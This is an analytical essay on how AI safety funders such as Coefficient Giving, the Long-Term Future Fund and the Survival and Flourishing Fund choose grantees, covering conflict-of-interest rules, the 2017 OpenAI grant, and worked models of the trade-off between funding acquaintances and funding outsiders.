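Funders usually want more agreement among reviewers because their scores are so inconsistent. In the studies that Hesselberg and colleagues cite, typically only 17% to 37% of the variation in individual scores came from differences between applications. To raise that share to the usual standard of 75%, a funder would need to average the scores of six to 15 reviewers.

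That calculation assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose each of four reviewers scores applications out of 100, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10. If their errors are independent, the error in their average score has a standard deviation of 5. If half of the variance in each reviewer's errors comes from a bias they all share, that standard deviation rises to 7.9, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below about 7. Yet the reviewers with the shared bias will agree more, because only the other half of the variance makes their scores differ. A funder who judged the two panels by how well their members agreed would therefore choose the less accurate one.

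## How AI safety funders find and judge applicants

In most AI safety grantmaking, one or two people study a proposal and a few colleagues approve it. Funders of this kind are trust-based, meaning that they have few decision-makers, who rely heavily on personal knowledge and referrals rather than formal scoring. They now handle a lot of money. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. In 2025 a single funder, Coefficient Giving, gave over $400 million, and it planned to give over $1 billion in 2026. (80,000 Hours is a careers advice charity. Coefficient is its main funder, and the article's author used to work there.)

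### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends grants for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and other donors to fund. A grant investigator on its staff examines each proposal and writes the case for it, usually for senior colleagues to approve. In a job notice, Coefficient said its AI governance team had eleven people and that it expected each policy adviser who makes grants to direct at least $10 million.

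Some applicants reach Coefficient Giving through open calls. For its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, applicants first filled out a short form meant to take no more than an hour. Those who passed wrote a full proposal, and only those who passed that second stage met an investigator. Coefficient listed six criteria, including the applicant's track record, strategic judgement and plan for reducing catastrophic risk, but it weighed them "holistically" instead of giving points. It sometimes consulted outside advisers. Most people it turned down at the first stage got no feedback.

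Coefficient Giving expected to spend about $40 million on its 2025 call for technical research. It listed 21 research areas and admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew. Applicants began by submitting a 300-word form, which is quick for outsiders to complete but gives unknown applicants little room to prove themselves.

Coefficient's staff also seek out people who haven't applied. 80,000 Hours describes grantmakers searching for people at conferences, reading new work and asking its authors what they would do with a million dollars, or thinking up an organisation and then finding someone to run it. Coefficient closed the governance call in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time on this kind of search. Outsiders can answer an open call, but they have little control over whether a grantmaker approaches them. Some calls stayed open, including Coefficient's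 programme for training and field-building, which accepts applications from individuals at any time.

AI safety grantmakers seldom calculate a proposal's cost-effectiveness. According to 80,000 Hours, they mostly judge proposals by combining personal rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar grants. They also ask people who have worked closely with the applicant, or neutral experts, because applicants have reasons to exaggerate.

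### The Long-Term Future Fund and its successor

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, often to individuals. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, an average of about $43,000. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average score was high enough. Anyone could apply, but the fund often sent rejected applicants only a standard letter.

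The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) decided in 2026 to close it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, their leader explains that the fund had relied on judges who spent most of their time doing the sort of work it funded. He argues that full-time grantmakers have too little contact with real projects to recognise good ideas that other people overlook. Practitioners probably know more about current work, but they are also more likely to be judging their own colleagues, collaborators and rivals.

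EA Funds is replacing the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) with the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has a full-time head and is hiring one full-time grantmaker, and LTFF's former leader advises them. Applicants can apply at any time and don't need an introduction. The fund expects most grants to be under $150,000 and plans to publish quarterly reports explaining some of them.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons

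The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recruits a new panel of judges, called recommenders, for each funding round. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve recommenders; the other three chose to stay anonymous. The 2025 round distributed about $35 million.

At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders first enter their own valuations of the applicants into a program that simulates how the money would be divided. They then discuss their disagreements and revise their valuations. The funders decide how far to defer to each recommender and, in at least one round, could also adjust the amounts. Because the panel doesn't vote on each grant, one enthusiastic recommender can be enough, and an applicant gains more from one strong supporter than from several people who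 mildly approve.

Applicants to Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round first needed a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration. The fund automatically requested this quicker, preliminary award for them when they applied. A committee of Tallinn, the fund's advisers and two to five anonymous voters also makes grants without taking applications, according to text from the fund reproduced by Granted AI, a grant listing service.

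In 2026, Oliver Habryka, one of LTFF's managers, launched *Lightcone Commons*, another platform that uses the same software. It invites anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year to join, and pays evaluators 2% of what they recommend. It expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Funders choose which evaluators to follow, and nobody can veto a recommendation.

However, a new platform may have some of the same judges as existing funds. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz says he will be an evaluator in the first round and has taken part in SFF four times. Habryka and LTFF's leader are also participating, and LTFF has passed on most of its pending applications. An applicant rejected by one of these funds may therefore be judged by some of the same people at the next.

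Regranting programmes give several people each a budget to spend as they see fit. Supporters hope this will help applicants who don't know the main funders. A sceptic in a discussion of Open Philanthropy's grants suspected that the new grantmakers would mostly be people who already received grants, which would keep the money in the same network.

### Longview Philanthropy

Longview advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. When it recommends a grant, it gives donors numerical predictions of what the project will achieve. It sends reports on its private funds only to donors, partly so it can support confidential work.

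Longview is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to the public. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds on behalf of donors, had relied on only that fund and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) for reducing catastrophic risks, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only one was available and ready for evaluation, and that one works on nuclear weapons. Donors who want an outside opinion on an AI safety fund will probably have to wait until 2027.

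### Rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires each grant investigator to keep a list of relevant relationships, including family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. For each conflict, Coefficient's lawyers may recommend informing whoever approves the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or having the investigator withdraw. Their recommendation depends partly on whether another suitable reviewer is available, so conflicts may be treated more leniently in specialities with few experts, where people are most likely to know each other.

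LTFF's managers had a looser understanding of when to withdraw. One of them said a manager would certainly withdraw over a romantic relationship, very likely over an employer or housemate, and probably over a close friend. Managers disclosed other ties but normally still took part. At SFF, recommenders in an earlier round voted on what counted as a conflict. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion or fund the project, though others on the panel could.

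Grantmakers may not want to tell colleagues about their private lives, so *COI policies for grantmakers* proposes letting them withdraw from a decision without saying why. It also proposes treating housemates and co-workers as a moderate conflict of interest, and partners and close family as a high one.

These rules can stop someone from approving a partner's grant, but they do much less about weaker ties, which are common in a small field. When LTFF moved money to Lightcone Commons, the platform waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A reader replied that many recipients would still be friends and former colleagues of the people deciding, but thought this was inevitable and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

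### The OpenAI grant

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. This was much more than it had given to other groups working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and would oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. Open Philanthropy expected to gain more from this partnership than from the research the grant funded.

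Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers in judging OpenAI to be one of the two organisations that best fitted its aims. It didn't say whether Amodei and Christiano were among the advisers it consulted, but it did talk to other AI labs and safety organisations before deciding.

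Open Philanthropy considered some of its ties to OpenAI an advantage because staff who already knew each other would communicate more easily. The disclosure shows how close a funder and a grantee could be, but it doesn't show that friendship decided the grant, since a funder with no friends at OpenAI might also have thought it important enough to fund.

Outsiders can't tell how unusual the case was. Five months later, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such disclosures by default and removed most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that some of them had needlessly invaded the privacy of staff and grantees. Staff still have to disclose these relationships to the people who approve grants. Coefficient now also discourages staff from serving on grantees' boards but allows it under some conditions.

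### The case against informal judgement

The most detailed criticism came in 2025 from the former head of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He had a stake in the matter because Open Philanthropy, Longview, LTFF and Macroscopic Ventures had all refused to fund the center, and it had run out of money to pay its staff.

He argued that funders favour research over political advocacy because most of them used to be researchers. To support this, he looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at these four funders and SFF. He found one clear expert in advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each person in the last group as 15% of one, which gave the equivalent of five advocates. He counted 19 researchers in the same way, nearly four for every advocate.

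Researchers outnumber advocates however the five borderline cases are classified, but this ratio ranges from about two to one if all five are advocates to nearly nine to one if all five are researchers. He made the classifications himself, mostly from LinkedIn profiles and staff biographies, and some of the borderline cases were jobs that Longview hadn't filled yet.

It is less clear that this affects what gets funded. By his own estimate, US AI governance has about three researchers for every advocate. Funders who picked staff and grantees at random from that field would end up with a similar mix in both groups, so much of the resemblance between them could be baseline homophily. To show favouritism, he would need to know how many good advocacy proposals the funders had refused.

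His second criticism was that funders use personal impressions in place of written criteria. He had spent five years helping US counties award money for homelessness services, using published scoring sheets and independent panels. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, but with the freedom to overrule the scores if they explained why. When Open Philanthropy turned the center down, it told him that it doubted the center's political skills and lobbying record, but not how it had measured them. One SFF recommender reported mostly deferring to people in Washington. This may have been sensible, but it made the result depend on whom the recommender happened to know.

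Simple favouritism doesn't explain his own case, though, because one of LTFF's managers had worked at the center and still wasn't convinced that its advocacy was worth funding. The funders may have judged the center correctly, and the tie may have helped at least one of them see its weaknesses.

### The case for relying on a few well-connected judges

Karnofsky argued the opposite in a 2016 Open Philanthropy essay on what he called hits-based giving. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a funder who cares about the average should be willing to back projects that will probably fail. Karnofsky suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind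 the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

In Karnofsky's view, missing one great project is worse than funding several poor ones. Great projects often look strange at first, and the few people who see their promise are likely to know each other. He wrote that he lived and spent much of his time with people who shared his values and his interest in giving effectively. Barring them from advising him or seeking grants would have excluded some of the people whose opinions he valued most. He therefore argued against putting extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest or intellectual bubbles.

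He gave a similar reason for having few decision-makers: a large group tends to compromise on grants that everyone can defend, and those are unlikely to be extraordinary. He wanted the person who knew most about a cause to choose most of its grants, and he didn't want staff to avoid a good project because the case for it was hard to write down. In 2016, he and Tuna still had to approve every grant.

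Karnofsky acknowledged that friendship greatly raises the risk of bias. He wanted staff to disclose their ties, look for the best counterarguments, understand the main issues themselves, ask how their relationships might be distorting their judgement, and consult colleagues without such ties. He thought Open Philanthropy should sometimes make a grant even if, after all this, it appealed mainly to friends.

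The case for funding friends is strongest when a funder's friends really are more likely to have the best ideas. But she may just be more likely to hear about and understand their ideas, and a small number of grants won't be enough to show which is true. If each grant has a 1 in 20 chance of being a great success, 20 grants will include no great successes about 36% of the time, so a funder could favour her friends for years before the results gave her a reason to stop.

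Funders also say that too few people can do the job. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective applicants that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He said that without that person, the money would usually sit unspent for another year. Delay can also lose good projects. A colleague described two researchers leaving a major AI lab who had other job offers and probably wouldn't have started their organisation if Coefficient had been slower. Insisting on judges with no ties would make the shortage worse. But LTFF's former leader doubts that evaluation time is the main constraint, and thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice what others have missed.

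Grantmaking staff have also defended informal judgement. One worried that scoring lobbyists on how many meetings they held with Congress would lead to a lot of useless meetings. A critic replied that funders could score the quality of the meetings too. An LTFF manager said the fund had no common criteria because it deliberately chose managers who disagreed. Another once liked the idea of estimating how much each grant would reduce the chance of catastrophe, but came to think such estimates were too hard to get right.

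Open Philanthropy's AI policy staff have also denied that they overlook people outside their circle. They said they had searched for years for good proposals from right-of-centre policy groups, and had more money for such work than promising projects to fund. A critic replied that they hadn't met most of the people who could do it. Both could be right, since a thorough search through one's own contacts can still miss people.

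### New donors and missing records

AI safety may soon receive much more money. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could add $37–100 billion a year to philanthropy of all kinds once the two companies go public. Even a small share of this would exceed what AI safety receives now. Some of the new donors already have ties to the field's funders. In 2017, Dario Amodei was both an adviser to Open Philanthropy and an employee of one of its grantees. He later co-founded Anthropic, whose founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

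Government programmes tend to publish more about who applied. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs the £27 million Alignment Project, which includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project's first round received over 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and funded 60, about 7% of the total. NIH goes further and publishes funding rates by race and gender.

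The private funders publish much less. Coefficient Giving lists many of its grants in public databases, leaving out some where publicity could be dangerous, and LTFF had a public database too. But none of the private funders described here publishes which applicants it refused and what ties they had to its staff, or what share of its grants goes to friends, former colleagues or people its staff approached first. They also don't publish success rates by applicants' race, gender or university. Without this information, outsiders can't compare applicants who have ties to a funder with those who don't, as Li did at NIH, so they can't check the critics' suspicions or the funders' assurances.

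EA Funds expects to publish the Transformative AI Fund's first quarterly report before the end of 2026. It has promised figures on grants by cause and size, but hasn't mentioned data on rejected applicants or on ties between applicants and grantmakers.

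## What the evidence predicts for small AI safety funders

Without records of rejected applicants and their ties to funders, we have to infer how network bias affects AI safety from studies of science grants and startup investments. Those findings apply to AI safety only if conditions there are similar.

AI safety funders vary greatly in size. Manifund, an online platform where people post proposals publicly for donors to fund, compares 13 of them in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving has about 75 staff working on AI safety, but eight of the 13 have the equivalent of three or fewer full-time staff.

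### Three kinds of funder compared

| | NIH panels | Venture capital firms | Small AI safety funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| What judges can see | Long publication records, preliminary results | Founders' careers, sometimes a product and sales | Often a short record and an untested idea |
| Judges per decision | Three close readers, then a committee | Three to five partners, often co-investors too | Often one or two |
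| Shared employers and friends | Common within a speciality | Common | Very common |
| When results appear | Papers within a few years | Exits after several years | Papers within a few years, effect on AI risk perhaps never |
| Who bears a loss | Taxpayers and patients | The fund's investors, and partners through their share of profits | Donors and the people the work was meant to protect |

Small AI safety funders resemble venture capital firms in several of these respects, but the people who approve a bad grant don't lose money on it, just as at NIH.

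Even NIH reviewers can't judge quality very well. According to the trade magazine Lab Manager, Casadevall and colleagues found that peer review could separate the top 20% of projects from those in the bottom half, but that rankings within the top 20% hardly predicted which projects would be cited most. An AI safety funder choosing between two recent graduates has less information than those reviewers have.

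She also has fewer people to consult. Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub report that about four panel members and four or five outside referees assess each proposal that reaches the second step at the European Research Council. Some AI safety funders use more judges. Manifund, for example, lists 15 evaluators for Lightcone Commons. But these funders share donors as well as judges. Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of Coefficient's money, also funds Lightcone Commons and is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round.

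These differences lead to four predictions. The confidence attached to each is a judgement, not a calculation.

### Ties should matter most where public records are thin

Knowing an applicant helps a funder more when she has little other information. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 10, as in the earlier alumni example, and that knowing someone gives the funder an extra impression whose errors also have a standard deviation of 10. If the applicant has a good public record, with errors of 5, knowing the applicant reduces the funder's remaining uncertainty from 4.5 to 4.1. If the record is thin, with errors of 20, it reduces her uncertainty from 8.9 to 6.7, a drop almost six times as large.

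This fits Garfinkel and colleagues' finding that alumni ties mattered less for founders from very selective universities. It also fits the evidence from Spanish promotion exams, where jurors' inside knowledge helped only with the more junior posts.

Ties very likely (about 85%) have the most influence on AI safety grants when the applicant's record is short. They probably also improve those decisions most, but this is less certain (about 65%) because a short record also leaves more room for favouritism. Li couldn't show that ties helped NIH judge newcomers, and investors did no better with founders they had overlapped with at university than with other alumni.

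How much a funder can learn from a personal tie depends on how the people know each other. One Long-Term Future Fund manager said he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he had written up, but that connections through a mutual acquaintance mattered a lot. An acquaintance who has supervised the applicant's research can help a funder judge her work more than one who has met her at a few parties and mostly knows whether she is pleasant to be around.

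### Judges from one circle should check each other least

Granovetter's point that close friends know the same things applies to grantmakers too. Gompers and colleagues suggested that similar co-investors might do worse because they want to agree and because they give too little weight to outside experts' advice and to the drawbacks of their favoured option.

An experiment with grant evaluators gives some reason for doubt. In *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities scored 97 projects, then saw other evaluators' scores and could change their own. The researchers varied how intellectually close each evaluator was to the people whose scores they saw, and found no measurable effect on whether evaluators changed their scores.

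This counts only partly against the prediction, because the experiment measured how people respond to disagreement. Judges from one circle may start with the same mistake and so have no disagreement to respond to. The experiment also varied intellectual closeness rather than friendship. About 65% confidence in the prediction seems right.

Evaluators were also more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones. A group that shares its scores may therefore reject unusual projects too easily. This supports Karnofsky's preference for few decision-makers, even if they miss some mistakes.

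### Slow feedback should leave favouritism uncorrected

A venture capital firm that backs its partners' friends will eventually see whether the friends' companies fail. An AI safety funder can count papers and jobs, but nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe.

Results can be hard to interpret even when they are public. ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander, backed an attempt to change how Seattle votes. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that the proposal failed, but a rival proposal that opponents had put forward as a distraction unexpectedly passed. Seattle got a new voting method, but it is unclear whether the grant was a success.

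Checking old grants also takes work that few people have a reason to do. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked up what had happened to grantees from the fund's first two rounds under new management. The review used only public information because involving other people would have taken much more effort.

Donors can stop giving to a funder whose results disappoint them, which puts some financial pressure on her. But donors from the same circle may share her opinion of her grantees. Complaints may prompt changes sooner than poor results do. According to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund set up a panel of outside organisations to comment on disputed grants after confusion and delays in its 2026 round. However, complaints are better at exposing a bad process than a weak grant to a friend, because the friend won't complain. Confidence in this prediction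 is about 80%.

### Outsiders should drop out mostly before applying

Black scientists submitted only 1.4% of the applications in the 2011 study of NIH, so most of their underrepresentation among grantees arose before review. AI safety has a further obstacle because people can't simply apply for most of the money. By Manifund's figures, only six of the 13 funders take general applications, and those six expect to give away about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total for all 13. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Coefficient also runs open calls and some of the money is counted twice.

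Most of the six are small. At these funders, outsiders are more likely to miss out because they haven't heard of the fund, don't expect to win, or chose another field years ago.

There is slight evidence that funders don't normally reach some good applicants. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Coefficient planned to spend about $5 million. It received 474 applications and is awarding about $13 million to 28 organisations, partly because the applications were better than expected. However, the call wasn't specifically about AI safety, and Coefficient may already have known some of the 28.

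Good projects are also lost at the decision itself. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, recalls that during his time at Coefficient he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough get rejected or wait too long, mostly because staff were short of time. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the programme funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some great ideas because it couldn't evaluate them in enough depth or had complicated conflicts of interest. (In the second case, a tie may have cost the applicant the grant.)

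So there is perhaps only a 60% chance that most good, unfunded outsider projects never reach a funder.

### An example with 20 grants

Suppose 200 people apply to a funder who can make 20 grants. She knows 40 of the applicants, and the other 160 are outsiders. In each group, 10% of the projects are hits, meaning they would succeed if funded.

She is better at judging people she knows. Among known applicants, she finds 80% of the hits promising, along with 10% of the rest. Among outsiders, she finds 60% of the hits promising, along with 20% of the rest. On average, her applicants then divide as follows:

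| Group | Applicants | Hits | Share that are hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, promising | 6.8 | 3.2 | 47% |
| Known, doubtful | 33.2 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Outsiders, promising | 38.4 | 9.6 | 25% |
| Outsiders, doubtful | 121.6 | 6.4 | 5% |

Applicants a funder knows are her best bets when she finds them promising and her worst when she doubts them. Those she doubts are worse bets than outsiders she doubts, because her doubts about people she knows are more often right.

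| Who gets the 20 grants | Expected hits |
|---|---|
| Names drawn from a hat | 2.0 |
| Only people she knows | 3.5 |
| Only promising outsiders | 5.0 |
| 12 people she knows, 8 promising outsiders | 5.3 |
| 6.8 promising people she knows, 13.2 promising outsiders | 6.5 |

Under the best plan, she still funds known applicants at about twice the rate of outsiders (17% against 8%), so unequal success rates don't prove favouritism. If she ignored the people she knows, she would get 1.5 fewer hits. Open Philanthropy defended its own practice similarly, arguing that ruling out everyone its staff knew personally would mean passing over some of its best chances at impact. The example supports that argument, but it doesn't support funding only people she knows, which would get her three fewer hits than the best plan and is worse than funding only outsiders.

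The plan with 12 grants to people the donor knows is the most instructive, because its flaw would not show in the average success rates. About five of the 12 grants go to doubtful applicants, who succeed only 2% of the time. Giving that money to promising outsiders would produce ten times as many hits. But the 12 grants succeed 28% of the time overall and the eight to outsiders succeed 25% of the time, so a donor who compared these averages might think she had been slightly too hard on people she knew.

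She could discover this by tracking those five grants separately, but she might never notice it if she looked only at averages. If the five were as good as the promising outsiders, there would still be a 24% chance that all of them failed, but only a 6% chance that all ten from two rounds did. With yearly rounds and results that take three years, she would have fairly good evidence about four years after she started.

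Adding a second judge would increase the hits among the 20 grants from 6.5 to about 9.2, if he judges outsiders as well as the first judge does and his mistakes are independent of hers. About 11.5 outsiders would seem promising to both of them, and half of those would be hits, which makes them slightly better bets than the promising people she knows. If he always agreed with her, the number of hits wouldn't change.

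Getting more outsiders to apply would help much less. Even with one judge, she already has nearly three times as many promising outsiders as she can fund, so doubling their number wouldn't raise her total. With two independent judges, doubling it would raise her total from 9.2 to 10. If outsiders mostly drop out before applying, that is a serious loss to them, but it may make little difference to a small funder until she has more money or gets better at telling promising applicants apart.

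EA Funds expects a lot of new money to reach the field soon, and the larger the funder's budget, the more hits she misses by staying within her network. With 60 grants, she could get about 13.6 hits by always choosing the most promising applicant left. If she first funded all 40 people she knew and then 20 promising outsiders, she would get nine. With only six grants, she would do best to give all of them to people she knows.

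### When favouring known applicants is right

The funder in the example should put promising people she knows first. Only very different assumptions would justify also putting doubtful people she knows ahead of promising outsiders.

Perhaps few outsiders are any good. For that to be the explanation, fewer than about one outsider in 120 would have to be a hit, compared with one in ten known applicants. That is an extreme difference, but the outsiders who reach a small funder may be worse than average because other funders have already turned them down. If another funder of equal skill had already taken every outsider it found promising, only 5% of those left would be hits. The ones she found promising would then succeed 14% of the time instead of 25%, which is still much higher than 2%.

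Even if she couldn't judge outsiders at all, one picked at random would still succeed 10% of the time. Very noisy signals are therefore a good reason to favour doubtful known applicants only when the outsiders are also weak, with fewer than about one in 40 succeeding. The signals may be getting noisier, since anyone can now have an AI system write a polished proposal. Manifund notes that Coefficient automatically filters out submissions to one of its programmes that appear to be AI-generated.

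Vetting costs matter more, because judging an outsider takes longer. The funder has to vet about four outsiders to find a promising one. If vetting each one costs more than 36% of a grant, she would get more hits for her money by funding outsiders at random. Funding doubtful people she knows would become the better choice only if vetting cost more than twice as much as the grant. For the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant of about $43,000, the 36% limit is about $15,000 per applicant, enough for many phone calls. For BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, it is about $2,600.

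Time may be scarcer than money. Hazell estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund usually did this work on top of long hours in other jobs, according to *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*. If the funder had time to vet only 20 outsiders, she would find about five promising ones. After funding them and the promising people she knows, she would have about eight grants left. She should still give those to unvetted outsiders, who succeed 10% of the time, unless a bad grant can do real harm.

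The risk that failed grants do harm is the best reason to prefer people she knows, though it is usually a reason to make fewer grants instead. If each failed grant cancelled out half a hit, funding promising outsiders would do more harm than good, but funding promising people she knew would still be worthwhile. In that case, she should make about seven grants and keep the rest of the money. Doubtful applicants she knew would be a worse choice than either group, since nearly all of them fail.

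The exception is when she can rule out serious harm only for people she knows. Long-Term Future Fund managers sometimes rejected promising applications after finding credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or broken contracts, which an applicant would leave out of a proposal. Suppose one promising outsider in 20 would do serious damage, and nobody she knows would. She should then prefer doubtful applicants she knows to promising outsiders if each case of serious damage would cancel out more than about 4.5 hits. Harm that large is plausible for work on dangerous capabilities or for lobbying that could discredit the field, but less so for a student's research stipend.

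### How rare large successes change the sums

So far every hit has counted equally, but funders such as Coefficient expect most of the good to come from a few grants. Hazell gives the example of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began as a side project by students. Coefficient first funded the programme in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, and the first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

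Suppose one hit in 20 is a great success, worth 100 ordinary hits. If great successes make up the same share of hits in both groups, and are equally easy to spot, the ranking of the plans doesn't change. The best plan has a 28% chance of including at least one great success, compared with 16% if she funds only people she knows.

Karnofsky argues for funding within a network on the grounds that great ideas may be concentrated there. But a funder who backs people she knows despite doubts about them would be justified only if their hits were more than ten times as likely to be great successes as outsiders' hits. That could be true in a tiny field where almost everyone who understands the problem has met, but it is harder to believe when hundreds of strangers with relevant skills apply.

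Great projects may also look strange at first, and she may understand a strange idea better if she knows the person behind it. Suppose she still recognises 80% of the great projects among people she knows, but among outsiders she is no more likely to find a great project promising than a bad one. Because there are four times as many outsiders, the mixed plan is still better, but only by about a fifth. If she couldn't recognise great projects in either group, her judgement and her ties would barely help her find them, and she could do about as well by drawing names at random.

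Rare disasters matter as much as rare successes. If more than about 2% of failed projects did as much harm as a great success does good, her grants to promising outsiders would be harmful overall. The limit is about 5% for promising people she knows but only 0.15% for doubtful people she knows, so fear of disaster is a good reason to fund the doubtful ones only if she is nearly certain they are harmless. Nobody knows what share of failed AI safety projects do this much harm.

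Results are also harder to interpret when a few grants matter so much. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that a few successes can prove the value of its regranting programme. In 2023, four of the programme's grantmakers gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research organisation that later merged with another, Resolution, and shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient. A success that large could make up for many failures, but it doesn't show whether the weakest grants to acquaintances were worth making. The later grant is also evidence of another funder's opinion, not of what the research achieved. In a small field, that opinion may come from the same network.

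### Data that would test the predictions

To test whether ties matter most for applicants with short records, researchers would need each applicant's public record at the time, their ties to the judges, the judges' scores, and what later happened to funded and rejected projects. They could then check whether scores predict results better for applicants with ties to the judges, and whether the difference is larger for those with short records. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored applications numerically, so its archive could be useful if the fund can protect applicants' privacy.

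Rejected applicants are the hardest to track, but Lightcone Commons makes this easier. It imports applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai (a new platform whose first round funded 33 of 581 applications), so some projects that one funder rejected will get money from another. If rejected outsiders do well with that money while acquaintances the first funder supported despite weak ratings do badly, she was probably too generous to people she knew.

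To test whether judges who share friends or employers are wrong about the same projects, researchers would need each judge's score before any discussion, a record of the judges' ties to one another, and the projects' later results. The 15 Lightcone evaluators form 105 pairs, which is enough for a first look if many of them rate the same applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's software collects valuations before and after discussion, so researchers could also use its data to check whether connected judges change each other's minds less often.

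To test whether slow feedback leaves favouritism uncorrected, researchers need forecasts of what grants will achieve, made in advance, and a record of which grants the funder was least sure about. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has made such forecasts for particular AI safety grants. Its forecast for research hubs run by the Foresight Institute accounts for work the hubs would produce without the grant. If a funder kept making grants to friends even though those grants repeatedly fell short of forecasts, the prediction that slow feedback leaves favouritism uncorrected would be right. Manifund publishes a list of each regrantor's grants, so researchers could compare individual regrantors over several years.

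The prediction that outsiders mostly drop out before applying is the hardest to test, because people who never apply appear in no funder's records. *We’re building grantmaking.ai* says most opportunities to fund AI safety work are behind insider networks, but this is the impression of people promoting an alternative. A funder could test the prediction by telling a random selection of university departments about a grant programme and comparing how many good applications come from those departments and from the others. Coefficient closed its AI governance call in January 2026, which allows a rougher test. If the share of its governance grants going to people its staff had never met then falls sharply, the open call was reaching outsiders whom the staff's own searches miss.

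## Can a funder keep the information and limit the favouritism?

In the example with 20 grants, the funder got 6.5 hits under the best plan, 5.3 if she favoured people she knew, and 5.0 if she ignored them. A rule against favouritism can therefore do more harm than the favouritism if it also stops her from using what she knows about the applicants.

### Keeping tied judges out of the decision

The usual rule is recusal, which means that a judge with a tie to an applicant takes no part in the decision. Recusal addresses favouritism and takes almost no time, but the evidence on how well it works is mostly indirect. Severin et al. found that reviewers suggested by Swiss applicants gave higher scores than other reviewers, even though recent co-authors and colleagues were excluded. A small fund can reduce this problem by choosing the referees itself.

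Recusal can also lose the best information. Li estimates that ignoring ties altogether would have slightly lowered the quality of the research NIH funded. Suppose the funder in the example passes everyone she knows to a colleague who has never met them and judges them as well as she judges outsiders. If she tells him nothing, the fund gets 5.0 hits. If she tells him honestly what she knows and he decides, it gets 6.5. But if she praises all her friends equally, he learns nothing from her and the fund gets 5.0 again. He should therefore ask her for facts he can check, such as which parts of a joint project the applicant did, rather than whether the applicant deserves a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar rule for recommenders with a conflict of interest.

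In a small field, recusing every judge who has a tie to the applicant may leave nobody to decide. Suppose a fund has four judges, each with ties to 40% of applicants. If those ties are independent, at least two judges can vote on 82% of applications. If each judge has ties to 80% of applicants, that falls to 18%. A fund whose judges know nearly everyone can therefore require recusal only for strong ties, such as those with partners, close friends and current collaborators.

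### Hiding who applied

The largest test of blind review comes from astronomy, where researchers compete for telescope time. The institute that runs the Hubble Space Telescope removed applicants' names in steps. It took the lead scientist's name off the front page, then cut first names to initials, then listed the team alphabetically, and in 2018 hid the team completely. *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) analysed 15,545 applications over 16 rounds. Men's success rate was about 5 percentage points higher than women's before the changes and 2.4 points higher afterwards.

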